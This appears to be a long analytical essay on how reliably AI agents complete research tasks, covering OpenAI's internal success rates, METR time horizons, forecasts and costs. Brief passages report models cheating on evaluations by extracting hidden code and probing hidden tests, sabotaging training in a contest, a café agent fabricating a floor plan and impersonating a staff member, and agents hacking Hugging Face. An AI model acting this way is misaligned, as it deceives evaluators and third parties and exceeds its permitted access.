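Researchers could also measure the weakest ability directly by giving a model fifty small studies, half of them with a hidden flaw, such as a token budget that cuts off a fifth of the runs or a counter that stopped working for three months. A good model would find the flaw, work out which conclusions it affects and redo that part of the study. The sound studies would show how often the model raises false alarms, which also take time to investigate. To count as 80% reliable on this test, a model would have to repair at least 20 of the 25 flawed studies and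 leave nearly all the sound ones alone.

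## The laboratories' records of their own research tasks

In most of the tests so far, researchers chose the tasks. AI developers also have records of what their own staff ask models to do from day to day, including vague requests and work that depends on broken software. OpenAI has published the most detailed figures, in two reports titled *Research acceleration* (2026). The first, subtitled *The view inside OpenAI*, appeared on 6 September and has success rates from January to July. The update, subtitled *The jagged frontier*, followed on 18 November with results up to October.

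In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition includes no success rate, so an agent that completed one in five of these tasks, with frequent help, might still meet it. The success rates in the two reports are more useful for judging one-hour and five-hour work.

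### How OpenAI scores its agents

The tasks are real requests that research staff made to coding agents, which can write code and start and monitor experiments. OpenAI counts anyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. For the September report, an AI system that OpenAI calls an agentic classifier judged whether the agents had succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time each would have taken a person.

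Staff chose to give these tasks to an agent, presumably often because they expected it to succeed, so the tasks are not a random sample of the company's research. A 46% success rate on them doesn't mean that agents can do 46% of all research tasks of that length.

The September results also leave out tasks with uncertain outcomes. If 20 tasks in 100 are uncertain and agents succeed on 40 of the other 80, the published rate is 50%, but the true rate could be from 40% to 60%. Success is probably hardest to determine for judgement tasks, such as suggesting what to study next, so leaving out uncertain cases would tilt the results towards tasks that are easier to check.

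The classifier may miss errors too. The automated judge for the Remote Labor Index passed two to three times as many of the newer models' projects as people did. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that OpenAI's agents often need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of work to correct. If someone finds a mistake only weeks later, the original session may still look like a success.

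### Success with a person's help

Between January and July, success rates generally rose for tasks of several lengths. But in the last six months of data, a person intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

This figure is the share of successes in which a person stepped in. It leaves out the failures, but is easy to misread as a failure rate of more than half. Suppose agents attempt 100 five-hour tasks, complete 35 alone and 35 after someone steps in, and fail the other 30. Half of the successes involved help, the failure rate is 30%, and the unaided success rate, which is the only one of these that measures reliability, is 35%.

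An intervention can also be much cheaper than a failure. If the planner's bus study had these odds, with an hour for checking and twenty minutes for each intervention, she would spend on average

60 + 0.35 × 20 + 0.30 × 300 = 157 minutes

on a five-hour study. If she gave up on the agent whenever it needed help and did the study herself, her average would be 255 minutes. The example assumes that she knows when to step in and what to say. An agent that asks which of two passenger counts to use makes this easy, but one that quietly uses the wrong count doesn't.

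### Unaided success from March to October

According to the November report, agents working on their own roughly doubled their success rate on tasks of two to four hours and nearly tripled it on longer ones.

| Human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These gains are large, but agents were still far from doing such work dependably. In October, about two in three tasks of four to eight hours failed or needed help.

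Success varied just as much between kinds of work. The next table combines OpenAI's own figures with others from its report that appear in TechRadar and in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT. The rates for communication, analysis and research infrastructure cover broad categories from August to October, and the others cover narrower tasks.

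| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving (running finished models for users) | 25% |

Code for serving models ranks last, although code is usually the best example of a checkable task. This code has to fit into a large existing system, and testing one part may not reveal a problem elsewhere. The table doesn't separate tasks by length, so some kinds of work may also score higher because their tasks are shorter.

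A change in the mix of tasks could raise the overall success rate even if the models did not improve. If monitoring made up 20% of tasks and serving code 80%, agents would succeed on 36% overall. With an even split, the same agents would succeed on 52%. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026), OpenAI warns that such changes in what staff delegate may explain part of the improvement.

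The September report gives some reason to take this seriously, because staff were already using agents much more for technical help and for monitoring runs, the two tasks at the top of the table. A monitoring task may also count as long mainly because the experiment takes hours to run, even if a person would only check it occasionally.

### Naam's sixteen minutes

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, used OpenAI's charts to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what models can do in real work. In September he put the 80% horizon on OpenAI's tasks at about 15 minutes for much of 2026. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, he used the newer data and put it at 16 minutes. He compared this with a horizon predicted from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark results into one score. In METR's data, the 80% horizon doubles with about every five extra ECI points. The predicted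 horizon was almost nine hours, 33 times as long as the one Naam found at OpenAI.

Google published a similar chart with its release of Gemini 4 Argon. Naam read an 80% horizon of about nine minutes from it, while a benchmark-based estimate was 41 times as long. The chart covers only one period, so it can't show growth. It also can't show that Google's models are worse than OpenAI's, because the two companies' staff may delegate different tasks.

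Naam raised the OpenAI figure to allow for requests that were ambiguous or impossible and for errors in the agents' tools. Such problems make an 80% standard much harder to meet. If 10% of requests are impossible, a model has to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, and if 20% are impossible, it has to complete all the others.

OpenAI's four success rates for March and October allow a rough check. The table shows the results of fitting METR's logistic formula to them, with the two groups of tasks treated as lasting 2 hours 50 minutes and 5 hours 39 minutes, the geometric means of each group's lower and upper time limits.

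| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided success at 1 hour | 46% | 63% |
| Unaided success at 5 hours | 14% | 37% |
| 50% horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min |
| 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min |

The 80% horizon for October matches Naam's partly by luck, because his figure includes an upward adjustment and this one doesn't. This one is also extrapolated a long way from tasks that take hours. If the October success rate on the longer tasks had been 30% instead of 35%, the curve would have been steeper and the 80% horizon would have been 36 minutes. Even that is far below nine hours, so Naam is right that the horizon in these records is much shorter than benchmarks suggest.

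Naam's claim about growth is less secure. He argues that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts. In the table, it rises by about a quarter in seven months, while the 50% horizon grows 2.6-fold, doubling every five months. The difference in growth comes entirely from the slope, which falls from 1.0 to 0.66. Nguyen and Fithian found that using a single slope for all models usually predicted METR's results better. With a slope of 0.83 for both months, OpenAI's 80% horizon would quadruple, from 7 to 28 minutes.

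Benchmark scores imply almost the same increase. OpenAI's best models gained 16.4 points a year on its internal version of the ECI, according to iXBT, or 9.6 points in seven months. At five points per doubling, the 80% horizon should have grown 3.8-fold. The same four success rates are therefore compatible with growth that fast or with almost none. Naam has more data in his monthly charts than these four numbers, but any estimate of the 80% horizon is sensitive to the slope.

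The size of the gap also depends on whose time the estimates describe. METR times newcomers, who took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers in its small comparison. If OpenAI's times are for its own experienced staff, a 16-minute task would, at those ratios, take a newcomer between 80 minutes and almost five hours. Naam thinks this difference could explain a gap of up to about tenfold, which would still leave a factor of three between OpenAI's records and the benchmark-based estimate.

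The experienced employee's time of 16 minutes may be more relevant to the planner, because she knows her job and is saving her own time rather than a newcomer's.

### Harder tasks, old logs and partial help

The 80% horizon could also look flat because staff give better models harder tasks. OpenAI reports that staff increasingly delegate longer and higher-level work. A horizon already accounts for length, so this would hide progress only if tasks of the same length became harder, which is plausible. A three-hour task might have been writing a well-specified script in January and finding the cause of an unexplained fault by October. Giving an old and a new model the same sample of past requests would test this. Without such a test, it remains possible that the change in tasks hid progress or, if monitoring tasks became more common, exaggerated it.

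The September results were also quickly out of date. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, guessed that OpenAI's staff got the later version of GPT-6 Astra only in late July. If so, nearly all the January-to-July data came from older models. The November results run to October, which largely removes this objection. They also show much of the improvement that Naam's critics could have hoped for. Models succeeded unaided on 35% of tasks of four to eight hours, though this is still far below 80%.

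Agents are useful to OpenAI's staff even though they are only partly reliable. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day at list prices, up 62% from September, and the heaviest tenth of users each used at least $23,000 a day. OpenAI also asked 101 staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power to one question and 40% of its staff to another. Infobae describes another survey, in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024.

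These answers are hypothetical, and the researchers would not have had to pay for the agents. Still, such strong preferences would be surprising if agents mostly wasted the researchers' time. More than two-thirds of researchers also had at least four agents running at their daily peaks.

However, heavy use is not evidence of reliability. In mid-August, OpenAI's agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents can replace. Some of those hours go into failed attempts, and a researcher who gives the same task to four agents and keeps one result uses four times the agent time for the same output.

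The September report contains signs that agents save people time. Several teams held office hours to help researchers with their experiments, and attendance fell during 2026. One team stopped holding them. Fewer people also asked for help in one of the main internal support channels, and OpenAI knows of no other channel staffed by people that received those questions instead. This suggests that agents answer many of the questions well enough, which fits their 72% success rate on technical questions.

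### Anthropic's index of its own research

Anthropic instead measures the share of its AI research and development that its Claude models "lead". It estimates that this share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers 2 to 4 hours* (2026), leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. In one example, Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired and tested it, and asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix.

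Anthropic's index weights tasks by the human working time they involve, and some of the ratings come from Claude itself. The index covers all research and development work, while OpenAI's rates are percentages of delegated tasks only. A company whose agents succeeded on 90% of delegated tasks, but which delegated only 5% of its work, would score very high on OpenAI's measure and very low on Anthropic's. The reverse could happen if agents led a quarter of the work but people corrected much of it along the way.

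The rise from under 1% to 26% shows a big change in how Anthropic works, if its ratings are sound, but it can't be converted into a success rate or a time horizon. The ratings could also distort the trend if a newer version of Claude applied a looser standard than an older one for what counts as leading. Rating all the months again with the same model would remove this problem.

In an outside assessment in November, METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their earlier rate (interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that help from AI probably explained most of the acceleration. The assessment had no control group, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.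 This dispute is about why models improve, so it doesn't show how often Claude finishes a five-hour task unaided.

### Ho's three reasons for the gap

Anson Ho's 2025 essay for Epoch AI, *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, offers three explanations for why time horizons seem longer than the tasks models can do at work. The best model's 50% horizon was then about an hour, and Ho asked why people still write their own emails if models can do hour-long tasks. OpenAI's records allow a partial test of each explanation.

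**Horizons depend on the field.** Ho cites an analysis by his colleague Tamay Besiroglu, according to which computers of the early 1990s would have had horizons of hours or days in chess. But the best systems in 2025 completed only a little over 40% of a set of simple computer tasks that took people a median of 112 seconds.

The choice of field can't explain most of Naam's gap, because METR's tasks and OpenAI's both involve software and AI research. But within OpenAI's work, the odds of success are 3.8 to 1 for monitoring training runs and 1 to 3 for writing serving code, an 11-fold difference. If tasks of both kinds are equally long, this equals an 11-fold difference in horizon with a slope of 1, or 39-fold with October's slope of 0.66. Ho's first reason therefore applies to kinds of work within one company as well as to whole fields. The planner could likewise find a model dependable for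 tables of passenger figures but poor at fitting those figures into the council's existing forecasts.

**Requiring higher reliability shortens the horizon.** For the best model in Ho's essay, the 50% horizon was about four times the 80% horizon. In OpenAI's October results, the ratio was about eight. This helps explain why METR's headline of a working week is about 150 times Naam's 16 minutes. The change from 50% to 80% accounts for a factor of eight, and the remaining factor of 18 is the difference between METR's tasks and OpenAI's at the same 50% standard. The higher standard doesn't explain Naam's own ratio of 33, which compares two 80% horizons.

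People fail at such tasks too. Ho notes that METR's contractors completed only about half of the one-hour tasks, but that many gave up because they lacked the right expertise, got bored or could earn more by moving on.

**Tasks in a job are hard to separate.** Ho looked at emails he had received and asked why a model couldn't have answered them. Writing the replies was easy, but to answer one about a possible job, the model would have needed to know his schedule and whether he was interested. To answer another, it would have needed to know what he and the sender had discussed in person.

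OpenAI's finding about interventions fits this explanation, since people often have to step in when an agent lacks a fact or a decision only they can supply. They may also step in to correct plain mistakes, so the overall share is only indirect evidence. The contrast between monitoring a training run and launching one is more suggestive. An agent monitoring a run mostly needs the information the run produces, but to launch one properly it may need to know which settings the team has already tried, what other work needs the same computers and whether the experiment is still worth doing.

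OpenAI's researchers still make most of the decisions about what to try. In the September report, high-level planning accounted for a minimal share of the agents' output. For GPT-6 Astra, researchers credited people with every main idea they named. For GPT-6.2 Astra, researchers working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex. One said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Another researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage for long. These accounts are evidence that models can contribute to tasks that require judgement, but the researcher is still doing the judging when they pick one good suggestion from many.

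Of the three reasons, the difficulty of separating tasks probably matters most for the gap between METR's results and OpenAI's, because the subject matter is similar and a gap remains at the same success rate. Differences in whose time the estimates describe could also explain much of the gap. These two explanations overlap, since an experienced employee is faster than a newcomer largely because she already has the context that an agent lacks.

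### Who measures, and what work they measure

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic choose which figures to publish about their own products, and outsiders can't inspect the sessions behind those figures. The companies may want to impress customers and investors, but they may also want to reassure governments that people are still in control. OpenAI's figures are more credible because they include rates as low as 25%, which do little to sell an agent. Even so, outside experts could learn a lot from a few hundred randomly chosen sessions by timing people on some of the tasks and checking the classifier's judgments on the rest.

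The work is also mostly technical. AI researchers know the tools unusually well, and many of their tasks leave logs and test results that an agent can read. The planner has fewer such records, and the question in her director's email may be unclear. OpenAI's engineers can also improve the agents' access to internal systems whenever that access causes problems. A council that buys a finished product can't do this as easily.

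Other staff at OpenAI also use agents heavily. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, Codex produces more than 85% of the model output that the company's average lawyer or recruiter generates, and the legal department's median use grew 13-fold between November 2025 and June 2026. These figures measure how much text the agents produce, not whether the work is right. Success rates for the lawyers' contract reviews, broken down by how long each review would take a person and whether anyone had to step in, would be a much better guide to the planner's one-hour task than any results for training runs.

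## Forecasts for the next model generations, and how earlier ones fared

Forecasters usually assume that the best model's time horizon will keep doubling at a steady rate. If the horizon today is h, the target is T and the doubling time is d, the wait is

wait = d × log₂(T / h)

If the best model has an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours, a five-hour horizon is 0.7 doublings away, or about three months at a doubling time of four months. The 3.1 hours falls between the low estimate for GPT-6 Astra on METR's tasks, a little under three hours, and the four hours that Naam read from METR's chart for Claude Mythos Preview. Starting from BRIDGE's estimate of 20 minutes for office work, five hours is 3.9 doublings away, or about sixteen months at the same rate. The table shows the wait in months for these and other starting points.

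| 80% horizon at the start | Doublings to 5 hours | Doubling every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 h (METR's tasks, spring 2026) | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3.1 h (example) | 0.7 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 20 min (BRIDGE, late 2025) | 3.9 | 12 | 16 | 27 |
| 16 min (OpenAI's records, October 2026) | 4.2 | 13 | 17 | 30 |
| 9 min (Google's chart, autumn 2026) | 5.1 | 15 | 20 | 35 |

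The first row implies that models should have passed a five-hour horizon at 80% success on METR's tasks by the summer of 2026. At the same four-month doubling time, they would reach that level in about March 2028 on the work that OpenAI's staff delegate. Each factor-of-two error in the starting horizon moves the date by one doubling time, or four months. The 15-fold gap between the horizons on METR's tasks and in OpenAI's records therefore moves the date by about sixteen months, while a 2.3-fold error in METR's human times would move it by only five.

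A forecaster can also extend OpenAI's success rates directly, without using a time horizon. OpenAI reports that unaided success on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35% between March and October. The odds of success grew 3.6-fold in those seven months and would have to grow another 7.4-fold to reach 80% success. At the same pace, that would take eleven months, until September 2027. The doubling method, applied to the same records, gives a date half a year later. With only two points in time, there is little reason to prefer either date, and both are too early if part of the rise came from staff delegating easier work.

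### The slower path to 95%

In the March edition of their MIT FutureTech survey of workers' ratings, Mertens and colleagues estimated that the leading models' failure rate halves every 2.4 to 3.2 years, depending on task length. Models failed about 35% of three- to four-hour tasks in the third quarter of 2025. At that rate of improvement, they would reach 80% success between mid-2027 and spring 2028, after 0.8 halvings, and 95% between 2032 and 2034, after 2.8 halvings.

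This calculation treats the halving time as constant, but Mertens and colleagues measured it at one date, December 2024, and it shortens as models improve. In their July equation, each year adds 0.411 to the log-odds of success. If p is the current success rate, the halving time is

halving time = ln 2 / (0.411 × p)

This gives 2.6 years at 65% success and 1.9 years at 90%. The equation itself predicts that the leading models will reach 80% on five-hour tasks in early 2027 and 95% around the end of 2030. For one-hour tasks, the dates are August 2026 and mid-2030.

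Even on this faster schedule, going from 80% to 95% takes almost four years. The odds of success must rise 4.75-fold, from 4:1 to 19:1, and in the survey they grow by only about half each year. In METR's formula with a slope of 1, the odds on a given task double whenever the horizon doubles, so at four months per doubling the same rise takes nine months. With the flatter slope of Claude Opus 4.6, it takes fifteen months.

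Both methods assume a logistic curve. They disagree because the survey's curve is much flatter, which means that doubling the horizon adds little reliability on any one task. Neither curve is well tested at a 95% success rate, because faulty tasks and mistaken ratings limit how high measured success can go.

In March, Mertens and colleagues projected success rates of 80% to 95% on most text-based tasks by 2029, and close to 90% on tasks that take a few hours. They called this an upper bound because growth in computing power and improvements in algorithms and hardware could all slow. They got similar results with another curve, but warned that forecasts of near-perfect success depend heavily on the curve's shape. The projected rates are also only for "minimally sufficient" work, and superior work would take several more years.

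### Forecasts of task length

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, forecast that the best measured model would have a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. The best at the time was Claude Opus 4.5, at about five hours. The trend since 2019 pointed to a little under 20 hours, but she raised her estimate because growth might have sped up (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). She gave a 60% chance of a result between 15 and 40 hours.

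In February, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In March, Cotra wrote in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that her forecast already felt much too conservative, and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by December. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of 19 software engineering tasks of more than eight hours at least some of the time, but it solved only four of them reliably.

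METR's November result of about a working week is at the top of Cotra's January range and well below her March guess. But GPT-6 Astra came out in September, and if the trend continued, a model released at the end of December would have a horizon of about 80 hours, much closer to the March guess. The January median was therefore probably too low, mainly because Cotra relied on the slower trend since 2019. Starting from Opus 4.5's five hours, a four-month doubling time would have given about 48 hours by the end of the year.

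In her March revision, she relied heavily on METR's very uncertain estimate for Opus 4.6. Lee warned in April that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact. METR's November trend continued at roughly its earlier pace, which supports his caution.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected much longer horizons. By Naam's account, its 2025 scenario *AI 2027* predicted that by late 2026 models would do software tasks that take people months, and by the end of 2027 tasks that take more than a year. Two months of work is about 330 hours, which is about three doublings above METR's figure of one working week, or about a year of progress at the recent pace. The scenario assumed fast progress, and the group has since revised its forecasts. Naam adds that the group's members had recognised that horizons might be much shorter on real work than on METR's tasks.

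Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, did better with a different method. Naam reports that Todd used Anthropic's internal index of benchmark scores to estimate that the best available models could do tasks of 30 to 40 hours. This is close to METR's figure of a working week, so benchmark scores seem to predict horizons on METR's tasks quite well. They were poor predictors of the horizon in OpenAI's records, which suggests the main problem is applying METR's results to other work.

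Predictions of a slowdown have fared badly so far. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* argued that the doubling time would probably return from about 3.5 months to the older seven months in 2026 or 2027. It attributed the recent fast gains to developers putting more computing power into reinforcement learning, which they could not keep multiplying as quickly once it took up a large share of their total. The November trend shows no such slowdown on METR's tasks, but a trend fitted over several years would take time to reveal one, and the forecast period runs through 2027.

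Commenters on that essay pointed out that the 80% horizon was already growing more slowly than the 50% horizon. It had risen from 20 minutes for o3 to 63 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6 in about ten months, doubling every six months. A few months later, Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of about four hours, while extending that trend would have given at most an hour and a half.

Informal predictions also changed quickly. The podcast host Wiblin recalls in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and thought it would take another decade to make them work. Two months later, new coding agents had changed his mind. Wiblin had been preparing a video on why experts were becoming more pessimistic, and says it may be the worst-timed thing he has published. Both had good reasons to doubt the agents of autumn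 2025, but new models arrive so often that such judgements can be out of date within weeks.

Forecasts of horizons can be hard to score. In June, METR (2026) began measuring GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and found that the result depended heavily on how the evaluation treated cheating. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same standard harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others, its intermediate submissions contained exploits designed to reveal the hidden tests. A forecast of the model's horizon could therefore have been right or wrong depending on how METR scored the cheating. METR also skips some models, so a forecast can go unscored.

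### Reasons to expect continued growth

Wiblin attributes models' progress in software mainly to the automatic feedback that coding tasks provide, along with the high demand for coding models and their usefulness in AI research. He says that in 2025 many people expected agents to remain unreliable until researchers solved problems such as continual learning, the ability to keep learning on the job. As far as he can tell, researchers solved none of those problems, and models improved anyway because developers used more data and computing power.

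Developers can still increase that computing power. Wiblin says it is growing about threefold a year worldwide, and the companies' revenue is rising fast enough to attract more investment. He expects every large developer to train its largest model yet every year or two, with a sudden gain each time. In July he gave this explanation for Claude Mythos Preview, which represented about six months of progress in three months on Anthropic's internal index. Over the next two months, though, progress seemed to return to the old pace.

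METR's November assessment of Anthropic suggests a more lasting acceleration. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data, including results from three models better than any the public had seen. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. METR estimated the overall speed-up at about twofold, plausibly 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed about 80% of it to help from AI.

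*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, from thezvi's newsletter, reports that AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. It puts METR's finding several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, even though models' task lengths are behind the scenario. Both can be true because models can speed up research without doing long projects alone. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers use models mainly as assistants.

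METR also saw no major obstacle to progress over the next 12 months, whether in algorithms, computing power or data. But its view of possible obstacles changed several times during the review, and it says it has no confidence in this conclusion. If models also improved twice as fast on the work in OpenAI's records, the 17-month wait in the table would fall to about eight and a half months. But Anthropic's index measures tasks that are easy to check, so the acceleration may not carry over to vaguer requests.

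Cotra proposes another reason for rapid growth at the longest horizons. A month-long software project can often be divided into parts, so an agent that can do about two weeks' work might complete much larger projects by working with other agents. She doubts that this will work fully, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough could itself take two months. Dividing the work would also do little for the planner's bus study. She says even an eight-hour task is hard to split, because decisions about one part keep affecting the others.

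### What longer tasks cost

Progress could slow if longer tasks need disproportionately more computing power. Toby Ord, who proposed the half-life model, has argued that recent gains came mainly from inference scaling, which means using more computing power each time a model does a task. A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over all its users, but every task adds an inference cost. If Ord is right, progress should soon return to its pre-2024 pace, according to *METR Time Horizons*.

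If a model does a one-hour task for $5, and each doubling of task length triples its cost, it would do a five-hour task for about $64. A person paid $50 an hour would cost $250. The two would cost the same, around $2,600, at about 51 hours, and the person would be cheaper for longer tasks. Costs that rose this way would limit the use of models for projects lasting weeks, but not for five-hour tasks.

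Greenblatt has disputed Ord's argument, and Wiblin concluded in July that inference scaling had mattered less than people believed. Claude Opus 5 beat Claude Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase at a lower cost per task, which supports this view. But computing power isn't getting cheaper as it used to. Wiblin reports that its price had fallen by about 30% a year over the past decade, but that the cost of renting Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, rose by half between December 2025 and July 2026.

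A model's price matters more when its work often fails. On GDPx, GPT-6 Astra cost about $54 per task. If the bus study cost the same, the planner's time was worth $60 an hour and checking took an hour, the expected cost in dollars would be

54 + 60 + (1 − p) × 300

where p is the chance that the model gets the study right. The council would break even at 38% success, compared with 20% if the model were free. At 80% success, the average study would cost $174 instead of $300. At current prices, an improvement in reliability would therefore save the planner much more than a cheaper model could.

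### METR's expenditure horizon

METR has proposed a direct cost comparison called the "expenditure horizon", which The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes as the budget at which a model and a person achieve the same improvement. The model is better value than the person below that budget and worse value above it. The measure includes the costs of running the model, computing power for its experiments and human labour, and it counts partial progress.

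METR tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes in 82 documented steps. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind each step. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work for each 1% increase in speed. At $150 an hour, METR put the cost of each 1% at about $2,500.

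Six models then tried to improve on a record from March 2026, with up to $10,000 for each run. Their expenditure horizons ranged from zero to about $3,300. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be random noise. GPT-5.5 sped up training by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the models' ideas could in principle be used, but considered most of them minor adjustments to settings. The models also tried to cheat, for instance by switching off parts of the training just before the end.

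At METR's hourly rate, $3,300 buys 22 hours of a researcher's time. So on this task the best model was worth its cost up to about three days of human work, much more than the five hours of the bus study. But the speedrun suits models unusually well, because every attempt is scored by the time it takes. The planner has no comparable measure of whether a different choice of towns would improve her study.

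METR considers the human cost very uncertain, and its own figures are far apart. A 33-fold gain in speed is equivalent to about 350 successive gains of 1%, which would cost almost $900,000 at $2,500 each, but METR puts the total human effort at $250,000. The early gains were probably much cheaper than the later ones, so the result depends on which of them are compared with the model's gain. If a 1% gain cost people $1,000 instead, Claude Opus 4.8's 1.5% gain would be worth only $1,500, and its expenditure horizon could not exceed that.

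The test also left out Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and all newer models, and the models it included worked alone. Researchers usually work with models, choosing when to use them and which of the models' ideas to pursue. METR expects that, in theory, a well-managed combination of the two would beat either alone, but some of its earlier studies found that people did worse with AI than without it. Measuring the benefit would require comparing the same researchers with and without AI on similar problems.

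### Scarce feedback on judgement

Wiblin says the strongest argument that progress towards automating whole jobs will be slow is that feedback on messy work is scarce. A company's strategy may take months or years to succeed or fail, and even then nobody may know whether another choice would have been better.

He cites an Anthropic test of research judgement. Claude Mythos suggested a better direction in 64% of the cases where Anthropic's researchers later thought they had taken a wrong one, but in only 20% of the cases where they thought they had chosen well. The 64% is flattering because it covers only cases where the researchers thought they had gone wrong. AI also judged the suggestions in both groups. The planner would want such help before choosing her towns, when she doesn't yet know whether her choice will be a good one.

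Models have improved quickly in at least one simulation of open-ended work. In Vending-Bench 2, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine business. The best models finished with about $1,000 in mid-2025 and about $10,000 a year later. The test's creators think a good human player could make more than $60,000, a level models would pass with another tenfold increase over the next year. But the best strategy is specific to the simulation, and ruthless dealing raises profits, though developers have trained some newer models to avoid it.

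Results from real businesses are less encouraging. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, put one in charge of a café in Stockholm. The agent obtained electricity and broadband and managed two baristas, but it made up a floor plan for its outdoor seating application. It also impersonated an Andon Labs employee to try to get an alcohol licence. In two months, the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. Most new cafés run by people also fail, so the loss is weaker evidence about the agent's judgement than the invented floor plan is.

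Wiblin notes that no existing test can show whether the gap between clean and messy tasks is closing. Forecasters therefore can't use a doubling time from METR's software tasks to predict when models will be able to do the bus study. Models could manage it sooner than OpenAI's records suggest if training on checkable tasks also improves judgement, or much later if it doesn't.

### Pauses and delayed releases

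Developers and governments may also choose to slow down. Wiblin cites a statement in which more than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies call for an international effort to develop ways to manage the speed of progress. Anthropic's chief executive has called for something similar, according to Infobae. OpenAI reports that its researchers' documented work on safety and alignment rose by 77% from January to September. The growth sped up after July, when the company's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

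When a company holds back a finished model, users have to wait, but research doesn't necessarily slow down, because staff can keep using the model to develop the next one. METR's review of Anthropic shows that a company can have better models internally than the ones available outside it. A forecast for the best internal model therefore gives too early a date for the planner, who has to wait for a release.

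If the time horizon doubles every four months, a three-month pause in training would leave it about 40% shorter than it would otherwise have been. The same pause would lower the success rate on five-hour tasks by only about two percentage points, according to the July equation from the MIT survey.
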